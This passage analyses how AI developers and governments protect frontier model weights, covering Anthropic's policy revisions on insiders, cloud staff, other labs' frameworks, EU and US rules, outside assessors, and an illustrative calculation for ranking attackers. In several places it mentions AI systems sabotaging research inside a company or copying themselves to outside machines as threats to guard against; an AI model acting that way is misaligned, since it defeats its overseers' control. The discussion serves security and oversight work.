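The policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model deployed under ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded every "sophisticated" insider, which a footnote defined as anyone who had access to systems that process the weights, or could request it temporarily, regardless of skill. Anthropic therefore no longer promised to stop the employees who could most easily steal the weights.

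Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its log of policy versions. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons for it. First, the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause that, and few employees could steal the model anyway. Second, the threat from automated research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require stealing weights.

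The argument about weapons holds for a thief who keeps the model private, but not for someone who leaks it. Anthropic can block a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't recall weights that strangers have downloaded. The argument about research is even weaker, because a model that does a junior researcher's work would be valuable to a rival developer, including one that takes fewer precautions.

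Excluding trusted employees from the attackers a policy covers also weakens its promise to stop criminals. Gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account, and a system that assumes authorised staff are honest may not stop an outsider using their credentials.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one in time. The timing supports this suspicion, but there is no public proof. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that would have been too burdensome to keep. Its actual security may also have been stronger than its policy required. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a non-binding list of planned controls, including ending permanent high-level access to the weights, requiring a colleague's approval for temporary access, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. All of these would hinder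 the insiders whom the policy later excluded from its standard.

### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it in AI. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that weights are at most as safe as the companies hosting them. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, but an executive at one of these companies could give such a team nearly unlimited physical access to the machines.

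Anthropic's deputy head of security, Jason Clinton, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. But another Anthropic employee said the scenario was outside the policy, because cloud provider staff with access to the systems also counted as sophisticated insiders. That employee was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought security against most opportunists was enough to contain that threat.

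Habryka thought hardly anyone outside Anthropic would read "insider" that way. He estimated that the broader reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but could not explain why the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights" rather than access to the weights.

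Suppose again that each person has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 5 to 10 per cent with 50 to 100 people, and 86 to 95 per cent with 2,000 to 3,000. The larger figures are surely too high as a forecast, since most people who can log in to a machine could not copy a model from it unnoticed, but they show how much the estimate depends on how one undefined word is read.

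Habryka estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think such a theft worth attempting within the next year. Others in the discussion thought this was far too high, because executives would risk prison and the company's reputation. Habryka seems to be right, though, that if Anthropic did not mean to protect its weights from its largest business partners, it should have said so plainly.

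### How commitments became recommendations

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. The ASL labels now describe only protections that already exist.

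Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. On the third point, it cited RAND's view that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security agencies. Anthropic also argued in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

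The first recommendation in the current July 2026 version covers a model that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer should show that its theft would not make individuals or fairly small teams much more dangerous, which requires precautions against opportunistic thieves. A model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists needed to invent new weapons should have protection against well-resourced groups, at roughly RAND's SL4.

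The strictest recommendations apply when a model can replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost, or when automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The developer should then be able to resist attacks by teams backed by the most powerful states. It should also restrict its own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", and show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. This policy is the only one of these company policies that names the chief executive as a possible attacker.

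Anthropic recommends security only around SL4 even for a model that can automate AI research, although such a model might attract a top-priority state operation.

The recommendations are also neutral between countries. Under them, a developer should prepare for the strongest attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, while members of the regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If China joined and kept its promises, an American company could in principle relax its defences against Chinese spies. Safety advocates might welcome that, but hawks would think it defeated the purpose of security.

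Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, research ways to resist the best-resourced attackers, and monitor its own AI development closely enough to notice suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It promises to delay a model that can automate research until it can show that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them, but neither promise applies in a close race with less careful competitors.

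Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges that argument itself. The defence is that a promise nobody can keep isn't worth much either. However, a failure to stop state thieves would at least have visibly broken a commitment under the old policy, whereas under the new one it is a gap between Anthropic's practice and its advice to others.

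### The delayed training run

In November 2026 Anthropic went beyond what it had promised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. He said no incident had prompted the delay and described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary.

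A delay before training protects weights better than a delay before release. Until training begins there is no new model to steal, so engineers can repair the systems that will hold it while mistakes do less harm. But six weeks is only enough for small repairs, since one expert thought that reaching even SL4 would take at least 18 months. The delay doesn't protect algorithmic insights at all, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and a spy could still copy the results.

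In a December 2026 response to Amodei's essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If they are right, the delay's value depends mainly on which security work Anthropic finishes before January.

### What the other developers promise

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. In RAND's terms, SL2 should stop lone professionals, SL3 should stop syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop ordinary state operations.

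This order suits hawks and people who fear a loss of control better than it suits people who fear misuse, because a model that could help terrorists make a weapon would have less protection than one that mainly speeds up research.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" in any of these areas must have strong security controls, and one rated "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. The framework describes types of controls, such as managing access and checking suppliers, but doesn't specify which kinds of attacker they must stop, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI expects the controls for a "High" model to stop a criminal gang or the Chinese state.

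xAI is clearer and less ambitious. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it aims at security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker, which leaves states out. Meta's framework of early 2025 limits access to its most dangerous models to a few people and calls for protection against hacking and theft. At the highest level, it qualifies this by what is technically feasible and commercially practicable, and it doesn't say whom the protection should stop.

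### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter asks each company to state which attackers it intends to stop. The list must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. A company therefore has to list Chinese spies only if it expects them.

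The code also treats AI models as possible insiders. Companies must guard against a model copying itself elsewhere or sabotaging their work, for instance by confining it to isolated machines. They must also check the backgrounds of people who could reach unreleased weights. These duties end when the developer publishes the weights.

The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one the public can download. Downloadable models are only about four months behind the frontier, so a frontier model could soon become exempt. The exemption makes sense for safety, because stealing a model adds little danger when a better one is free. It also makes some sense for national competition, at least for the weights, since China can download the better model too.

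In the United States, the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys. These must cover insiders, tampering, compromised suppliers and theft, with the strictest protection for systems that would most attract highly capable attackers. The Pentagon can impose them through its contracts, so they would not automatically cover a model that a company never sells to the military. Another provision keeps DeepSeek and other Chinese AI off the Pentagon's systems, but it addresses the risk of using China as a supplier, not the risk of theft by China.

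The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the clearest competition goal. Its text, archived as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, begins with the aim that America must have the world's most powerful AI systems. The plan directs the government to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects and to help AI companies protect themselves against hackers and insiders. It also calls for data centres for military and intelligence work that can resist attacks by the most capable states. Yet it encourages American developers to publish their weights, partly so that the world will build on American models. China can use published models too, so the plan pursues national competition by spreading some models while guarding others.

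President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 treats a frontier model mainly as a tool for hackers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, which would go first to trusted partners. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

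The order requires safeguards against hackers and insiders only for the government's own access, and doesn't make companies protect their weights from anyone. It also expressly rules out compulsory licences. Companies that stay out face no penalty, though Levi and colleagues think they could find it harder to win government contracts. The June order on foreign nationals was far more forceful, but it lasted 18 days. The September advisory was far more explicit about China but only gave advice.

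The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps establish who will check a company but don't specify which attackers it must be able to stop. If the new standards cover access to model weights, they could become the first shared American test of how well companies protect against insiders.

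### The priorities side by side

The dates in the table show which version of each company's policy it describes.

| Document | Attackers it covers | Left out or unnamed | What calls for more protection | Framed around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 (2025) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, staff without access to weights | Staff with access; states that target the company | Weapons help for novices; automating a junior researcher | Any thief below state level |
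| Anthropic's own plan (2026) | Most attackers, with monitoring of staff and AI | No promise to stop states | Help with new weapons; automated research | Any thief, and the model's conduct |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry (2026) | Thieves up to top states, staff up to the chief executive, AI models | Members of a credible safety regime | The same abilities | Any thief, and the model's conduct |
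| Google DeepMind (2025) | Lone hackers at SL2, up to ordinary state operations at SL4 | Top-priority state operations | Weapons and hacking help; faster or automated research | Any thief |
| OpenAI (2025) | No class sets the standard | Unclear | "High" or "Critical" abilities | What the model can do |
| xAI (2025) | Motivated non-state attackers | States | A general aim | Any thief below state level |
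| Meta (2025) | Hackers and thieves in general | No class named | High or critical risk | What the model can do |
| EU code | Non-state outsiders, insiders, AI models, others the company expects | States, if the company does not expect them | The model's abilities | Any thief, and the model's conduct |
| US defence act | Insiders, suppliers, highly capable attackers | Models the Pentagon does not buy | Value to attackers | Any thief; China as a supplier |
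| US AI Action Plan | Hackers and insiders; top states for military sites | No duty on companies | Use with sensitive government data | Competition with China and other rivals |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Criminals who use AI | Most thieves of weights | Hacking ability | What the model can do |
| White House Accord | None in the steps due by January | Depends on the coming standards | Not yet settled | How companies and models behave |

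The second column shows little of the protection that hawks want. The company policies that mention states tie protection against them to automated research or new weapons, and no American rule requires every frontier company to stop Chinese spies. On paper, the policies address safety advocates' concerns better, because nearly all of them respond to dangerous abilities. The largest gap for safety is the insider with access, whom Anthropic excluded in 2025 and several other developers do not mention.

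### How to tell whether a company keeps its promise

A promise is easier to check if it names an attacker, a date and a decision-maker, but few company policies include all three. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve policies on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

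The scores measure companies' written policies rather than how well they guard their weights, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. But Stelling and colleagues also found problems that apply directly to security. Many companies say that they "may consider" a step, or will take it "as appropriate", so nobody can show that they broke a commitment. Some had weakened their policies without explaining why. Anthropic's change log is valuable because it lets outsiders see exactly when the company excluded insiders and judge its reasons.

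In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) plans a broad programme to protect its systems against weight theft and interference with training, and aims to complete most of it by 1 July 2027. In the same document, Anthropic says it is plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It also lists the goals it expects to have mostly met by then, and the security programme is not among them. If both dates hold, the model that most needs protection could arrive several months before most of the programme is complete.

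The roadmap also shows the limits of letting a company assess its own progress. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to test how its research would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. The company moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September to work on more urgent repairs, and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. In October it judged that it had broadly achieved the goal, though it had put little effort into the physical controls. That judgment is defensible because the first phase formally required only a list of components and an estimate of costs and timing, but the word "achieved" alone would mislead readers.

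A published test is better evidence than a grade. Anthropic compared an automated system for finding jailbreaks with the outsiders it pays to look for them, on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The public roadmap has no such result for attempts to steal weights. Publishing every detail would help thieves, but a company could report how many simulated thefts an outside team tried, which class of attacker the team imitated and how many attempts reached the weights.

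Legal penalties give companies another reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaches its own, although it's unclear what counts as a breach. That is a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but it may still lead lawyers to replace a specific promise, such as stopping all corporate spies, with a vague one.

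### What outside assessors can see

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and one senior official approve it. The first, in February 2026, listed Anthropic's notable security controls. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of Anthropic's board, can also ask for a review. Reviewers see nearly all of the report, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements but not confidential details.

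An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's procedures, but it does not check the results. The firm could confirm that officials signed a report on time even if the security described in the report was poor.

Protecting secrets can make a company harder to check. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show the full Risk Report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to show the full report to at least 200 employees, because some of the contents are too sensitive to share with all of those staff. The change makes a leak less likely but leaves fewer people able to notice a false claim about security.

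Embedded evaluators can see much more than a report shows. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

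These groups specialise in what models can do, how they behave and how they work internally, so they are better placed to judge whether an AI agent might sabotage research than to find a foreign intelligence service hidden in a company's network. With the right access, they could still check simple facts that affect the risk of theft, such as how many people can copy the weights, whether anyone can approve their own request, and whether the chief executive can switch off the logs.

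No assessor can prove that a skilled spy is absent, and even a good test of the defences goes out of date as staff and software change. Each assessor with deep access also adds a person whom a spy could recruit, so a company should apply its insider controls to assessors too. It should not use those controls to hide what the assessors are there to find.

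## Ranking attackers and dividing a security budget, with numbers

A company that knows which thefts it fears most still has to decide what to buy. Suppose it can afford one of two large security packages next year. Package A would bring it fully up to SL3 and tighten its controls on insiders. Package B would harden its systems against the strongest states. A short calculation can show which package is better for safety, which is better for national competition, and how easily those answers change.

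### Chance times harm

The method comes from ordinary risk management. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), guidance from the American government's standards agency, multiplies the likelihood of an event by the loss it would cause. In one example, a hacking group has a 70 per cent chance of targeting a health records system and a 30 per cent chance of succeeding if it does, which makes the chance of a loss 21 per cent. The loss would be $1.3 million if the attackers destroyed the records and $2.5 million if they disclosed them, so the expected loss is $273,000 to $525,000.

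A security measure is worth the expected loss it removes. For each attacker, the company multiplies the cut in the yearly chance of theft by the harm that theft would do, and then adds up the results:

value of a measure = Σ (cut in yearly chance of theft × harm of that theft under the goal)

The cut depends on the attacker's skill and the quality of the defence, so it is the same whether the goal is safety or national competition. Only the harm depends on the goal, so two people who agree on every fact about the attackers can still disagree about what to buy.

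### Two packages at the same price

Every number in the following table is made up for illustration. The harm scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect the view that leaks and misuse matter most for safety, while Chinese espionage matters most for competition.

| Attacker | Yearly chance of theft | Cut by A | Cut by B | Harm to safety | Harm to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 4% | 3 points | 1 point | 80 | 40 |
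| Lone insider | 3% | 2 points | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Ordinary state operation | 6% | 2 points | 3 points | 50 | 100 |
| Top-priority state operation | 8% | 0 | 4 points | 50 | 100 |

Under the safety goal, A is worth 3% × 80 + 2% × 80 + 2% × 50 = 5.0. B is worth 1% × 80 + 3% × 50 + 4% × 50 = 4.3, so a safety advocate would buy A. Under the competition goal, A is worth 4.0 and B is worth 7.4, so a hawk would buy B.

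The reason is that most of the theft A prevents is by criminals and insiders, while nearly all of the theft B prevents is by states. Compared with B, A prevents four more percentage points of theft by criminals and insiders and five fewer points of theft by states. A is therefore the better purchase whenever a theft by a state does less than 0.8 times as much harm as a theft by a criminal or insider. That ratio is 50 to 80, or about 0.63, using the safety scores and 2.5 using the competition scores.

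A company that counted all thefts equally would choose B, whether its goal was safety or national competition. If the four attackers act independently, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 19 per cent with neither package, 13 per cent with A and 12 per cent with B. By choosing A, the safety advocate accepts a slightly higher chance of theft in return for fewer of the most dangerous thefts.

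Someone who holds both goals has to decide how much a point on one scale is worth on the other. A's advantage for safety is 0.7 and B's advantage for competition is 3.4, so this person should choose A only if a point of harm to safety matters at least about five times as much as a point of harm to competition. People who think a stolen model could kill millions may well give safety that much weight.

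### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes a single assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Goal | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Safety | **5.0** | 4.3 |
| Original numbers | Competition | 4.0 | **7.4** |
| Thefts by criminals and insiders harm competition at 100 | Competition | 7.0 | **8.0** |
| Thefts by states harm safety at 80 | Safety | 5.6 | **6.4** |
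| B works half as well against states until A is in place | Competition | **4.0** | 3.9 |
| B does nothing against top-priority operations | Competition | **4.0** | 3.4 |
| B costs twice as much (value for the price of A) | Competition | **4.0** | 3.7 |

A hawk may expect any stolen model to end up on the public internet, where China can download it. All four thefts then score 100, and only the total cut matters. B cuts eight points and A cuts seven, so B still comes out ahead, but its lead shrinks from 3.4 to 1.0. A hawk would switch to A only if they thought a public leak was at least a quarter worse than a secret theft by China, and most hawks think the secret theft is worse.

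Safety advocates' choice is easier to change. Someone who fears that a state would use a stolen model to build a more dangerous one might score theft by a state at 80, the same as the other thefts, and then B wins by 6.4 to 5.6. B wins whenever that score is above 64, so a safety advocate can reasonably buy protection against China first while still thinking that a leak would be somewhat worse.

B may also depend on A. Hardened chips and an isolated network do little good if a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee with broad access, or log in with a careless employee's password. If B works half as well against states until A is in place, its value to a hawk falls from 7.4 to 3.9, just below A's 4.0. That margin is too small to mean much, since B would rank above A again if it kept 52 per cent of its effect against states. The dependence also affects only which to buy first.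 Once the company has A, B is worth the full 7.4, and the hawk should want it next.

If the pessimists among RAND's experts are right about top-priority state operations, B loses the 4.0 it gained against those operations, and even a hawk should prefer A. A hawk who wants to spend heavily on SL5 therefore has to believe both that China is the greatest threat and that SL5 would work reasonably well.

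The equal price is probably the least realistic assumption in the example, because SL5 data centres would cost far more than an insider programme. If B costs more than 1.85 times as much as A, a hawk gets more for each dollar from A. Value for money isn't the only consideration, because a half-secured building may protect nothing, and a rich company may be able to afford both packages. Still, cost can overturn a ranking. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked areas of work by importance and then by cost-effectiveness. Only sharing information about incidents and managing the risks of AI agents made both top tens. A deterrence strategy came first for importance but missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where a hub for security resources came first. "Cost" in that ranking included the difficulty of organising the work, as well as money.

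### What to do first

These results suggest starting with A under either goal, unless the company's insider controls are already good or B would work well without them. RAND likewise recommends that a company get the measures for one security level working before it spends heavily on the next, because the cost rises steeply from level to level. For a company that has to climb several levels within a few years, RAND instead recommends starting the slow measures from the higher levels at once, alongside the easier work.

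Suppose A takes one year and B takes three. If a company finishes A before starting B, it gets B's protection after four years instead of the three it would take if it started both together. In the example, that lost year of B is worth 7.4 to a hawk and 4.3 to a safety advocate. But starting both together means paying for designs and deposits earlier, and some of the designs may turn out to be wrong.

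The slow items are mostly the buildings, chips and suppliers covered in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Vetting staff and searching for intruders belong mainly to A, but B needs them too, so they should also start early.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that a company could go from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months if the government made this a top priority. The expert quoted by Harris and Harris allowed more time than that for SL4 alone. In Dean's scenario, however, the leading American company adopts SL4 only after China has stolen its best model. A company that relies on fast government help may therefore get it only after such a theft.

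Few companies should wait for a complete ranking before they act. NIST advises organisations to fix obvious problems, such as default passwords, while they are still listing their risks.

A defender may do better, though, to delay some of the spending. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who isn't sure which of 25 possible attacks is cheapest for the attacker. A moderately uncertain defender who can invest only once does best to buy 12 defences, for a return of 31 per cent. If the defender can add defences later, it is best to start with nine and add more as attacks reveal the remaining weak points. Attacks then succeed in 6.1 per cent of rounds instead of 2.4, but the return rises to 53 per cent because the defender wastes less.

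That strategy suits losses a company can see and survive. In the model, each successful attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. A company whose weights are stolen may lose most of what it wanted to protect, and if the thief is a state, the company may never learn which weak point to fix. Böhme and Moore also leave out harm to the public, which is most of the harm that safety advocates care about. Waiting to learn from attacks makes more sense for the theft of passwords than for the theft of a model that can help make a pathogen. Even in their model, a moderately uncertain defender invests more at the start when upfront costs are large.

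### False precision

The decimal points make this calculation look more reliable than the guesses behind it. The safety advocate prefers A because its value is 0.7 higher than B's. If A cut the chance of theft by criminals by two percentage points instead of three, its value would fall from 5.0 to 4.2 and B would win, and nobody can measure that chance to within a percentage point.

NIST prefers ranges to single figures. In one of its examples, managers put the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 50 to 70 per cent and the loss at $1.7 million to $2.4 million. With the middle figure of 60 per cent, the expected loss is $1.02 million to $1.44 million. Using the full 50 to 70 per cent widens that range to between $850,000 and $1.68 million.

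NIST also recommends testing which assumptions affect the result most and comparing past forecasts with what happened. It warns that without data, an analysis may be "little more than a guess". Companies can learn from records of phishing and stolen passwords, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model, so the two largest chances in the example can't be checked against past cases.

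Published estimates help only a little. Dean defines each security level as a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal the weights within two months. An attacker who made six such independent attempts in a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would have a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Dean also assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the American employees with access to important secrets were working for the other side in 2024, roughly the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project. For a company with 1,000 such employees, that means five spies. The comparison is reasonable, but a wartime weapons programme differs greatly from an AI company.

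A rough calculation can support a firm conclusion if the conclusion holds across a wide range of inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the yearly harm from releasing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and compares it with a legal benchmark of $1 billion. The estimate is $27.2 billion, $135.8 billion or $271.6 billion, depending on whether the baseline for annual harm is $100 billion, $500 billion or $1 trillion. These figures are very uncertain, but all three exceed the benchmark. The choice between A and B on safety grounds is much less robust.

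### Attackers who change their plans

Attackers may try another route when one is blocked. When British banks began requiring a PIN for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but Böhme and Moore report that criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card. Banks had expected some of this shift, but losses from those purchases rose much higher than they had forecast.

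States are especially good at finding another way in. If they used other routes to undo half of each package's effect against them, A's value to a hawk would fall from 4.0 to 3.0 and B's from 7.4 to 3.9. B loses more value because it targets the attackers best able to adapt. The company could correct for this by estimating the chance that a state succeeds by its best remaining route, instead of adding up the routes the company has closed.

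*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that when attackers do research, a sensible-looking budget can save fewer lives than an alternative. In its example, terrorists can attack either of two targets, with a 60 per cent chance of success at the first and 30 per cent at the second. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at each. If the terrorists can find out beforehand whether an attack on the first target would work, and will try the second if it wouldn't, protecting both saves an expected 576,000 lives. Protecting only the first, which seems the obvious choice because that target looks more attractive to attack, saves 540,000.

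If the terrorists could learn little from research, protecting only the first target would be best. But a spy who spends a year inside a company's network can learn a great deal, so an AI company should be wary of spending its whole budget on stopping the attack it considers most likely.

Success rates from past attacks can also mislead, because they depend on who chose each type of attack. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, one type succeeded 46 per cent of the time and a second type only 11 per cent, even though both elite and ordinary attackers did better with the second. Elite attackers succeeded 50 per cent of the time with the first type and 91 per cent with the second, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5 and 10 per cent of the time. The first type had the higher overall rate because elite attackers nearly always chose it, while ordinary attackers nearly always chose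 the second. A company that ranks its weak points by past break-ins should first ask who was attacking each one.

Multiplying the average chance of theft by the average harm can also understate the risk, because attackers prefer the most valuable targets. Suppose half of a company's models would each do 20 points of harm if stolen, and a state has a 2 per cent chance of stealing each one. The other half would each do 100 points of harm, and the state has a 14 per cent chance of stealing each of those. Multiplying the averages gives 8% × 60, or 4.8 points of expected harm per model. The correct figure is 7.2, the average of 0.4 for the first half and 14 for the second. The company should do the calculation separately for each kind of model.

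For reasons like these, Cox's *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) warned against using such a formula to divide counterterrorism budgets. But the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break risk into parts. The two positions are compatible, because separating the parts shows where people disagree, even though multiplying them gives a poor guide if the attacker can respond to the budget.

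### One goal's label on the other's spending

A manager who wants B may get money for it more easily by citing safety, and one who wants A may do so by mentioning China. In the example, buying B in the name of safety gives up 0.7 of safety value a year, and buying A in the name of competition gives up 3.4 of competition value a year.

How a company labels its main threat can affect even how it constructs its buildings. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the parts of the government's rules for secure facilities that a company needs depend on whether it mainly wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, AI systems that act on their own, and the theft of algorithmic insights. A company worried about terrorists running a stolen model has a good reason to protect the weights, but only a weak reason to soundproof every room where researchers discuss their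 ideas.

Commercial interests can also influence a ranking. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and the firm's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. The experts ranked specifications for top-tier security testing second for cost-effectiveness. The conflict of interest is no reason to dismiss this result, because the paper discloses it and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. A company should expect its own security staff and suppliers to disclose their conflicts too.

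Anyone who proposes a large purchase should therefore say which attacker accounts for most of its value, and under which goal. Of B's 4.3 points for safety, 3.5 come from stopping states. A manager who calls B a safety measure relies on the claim that a model obtained by a state could cause a catastrophe, and should have to defend that claim.
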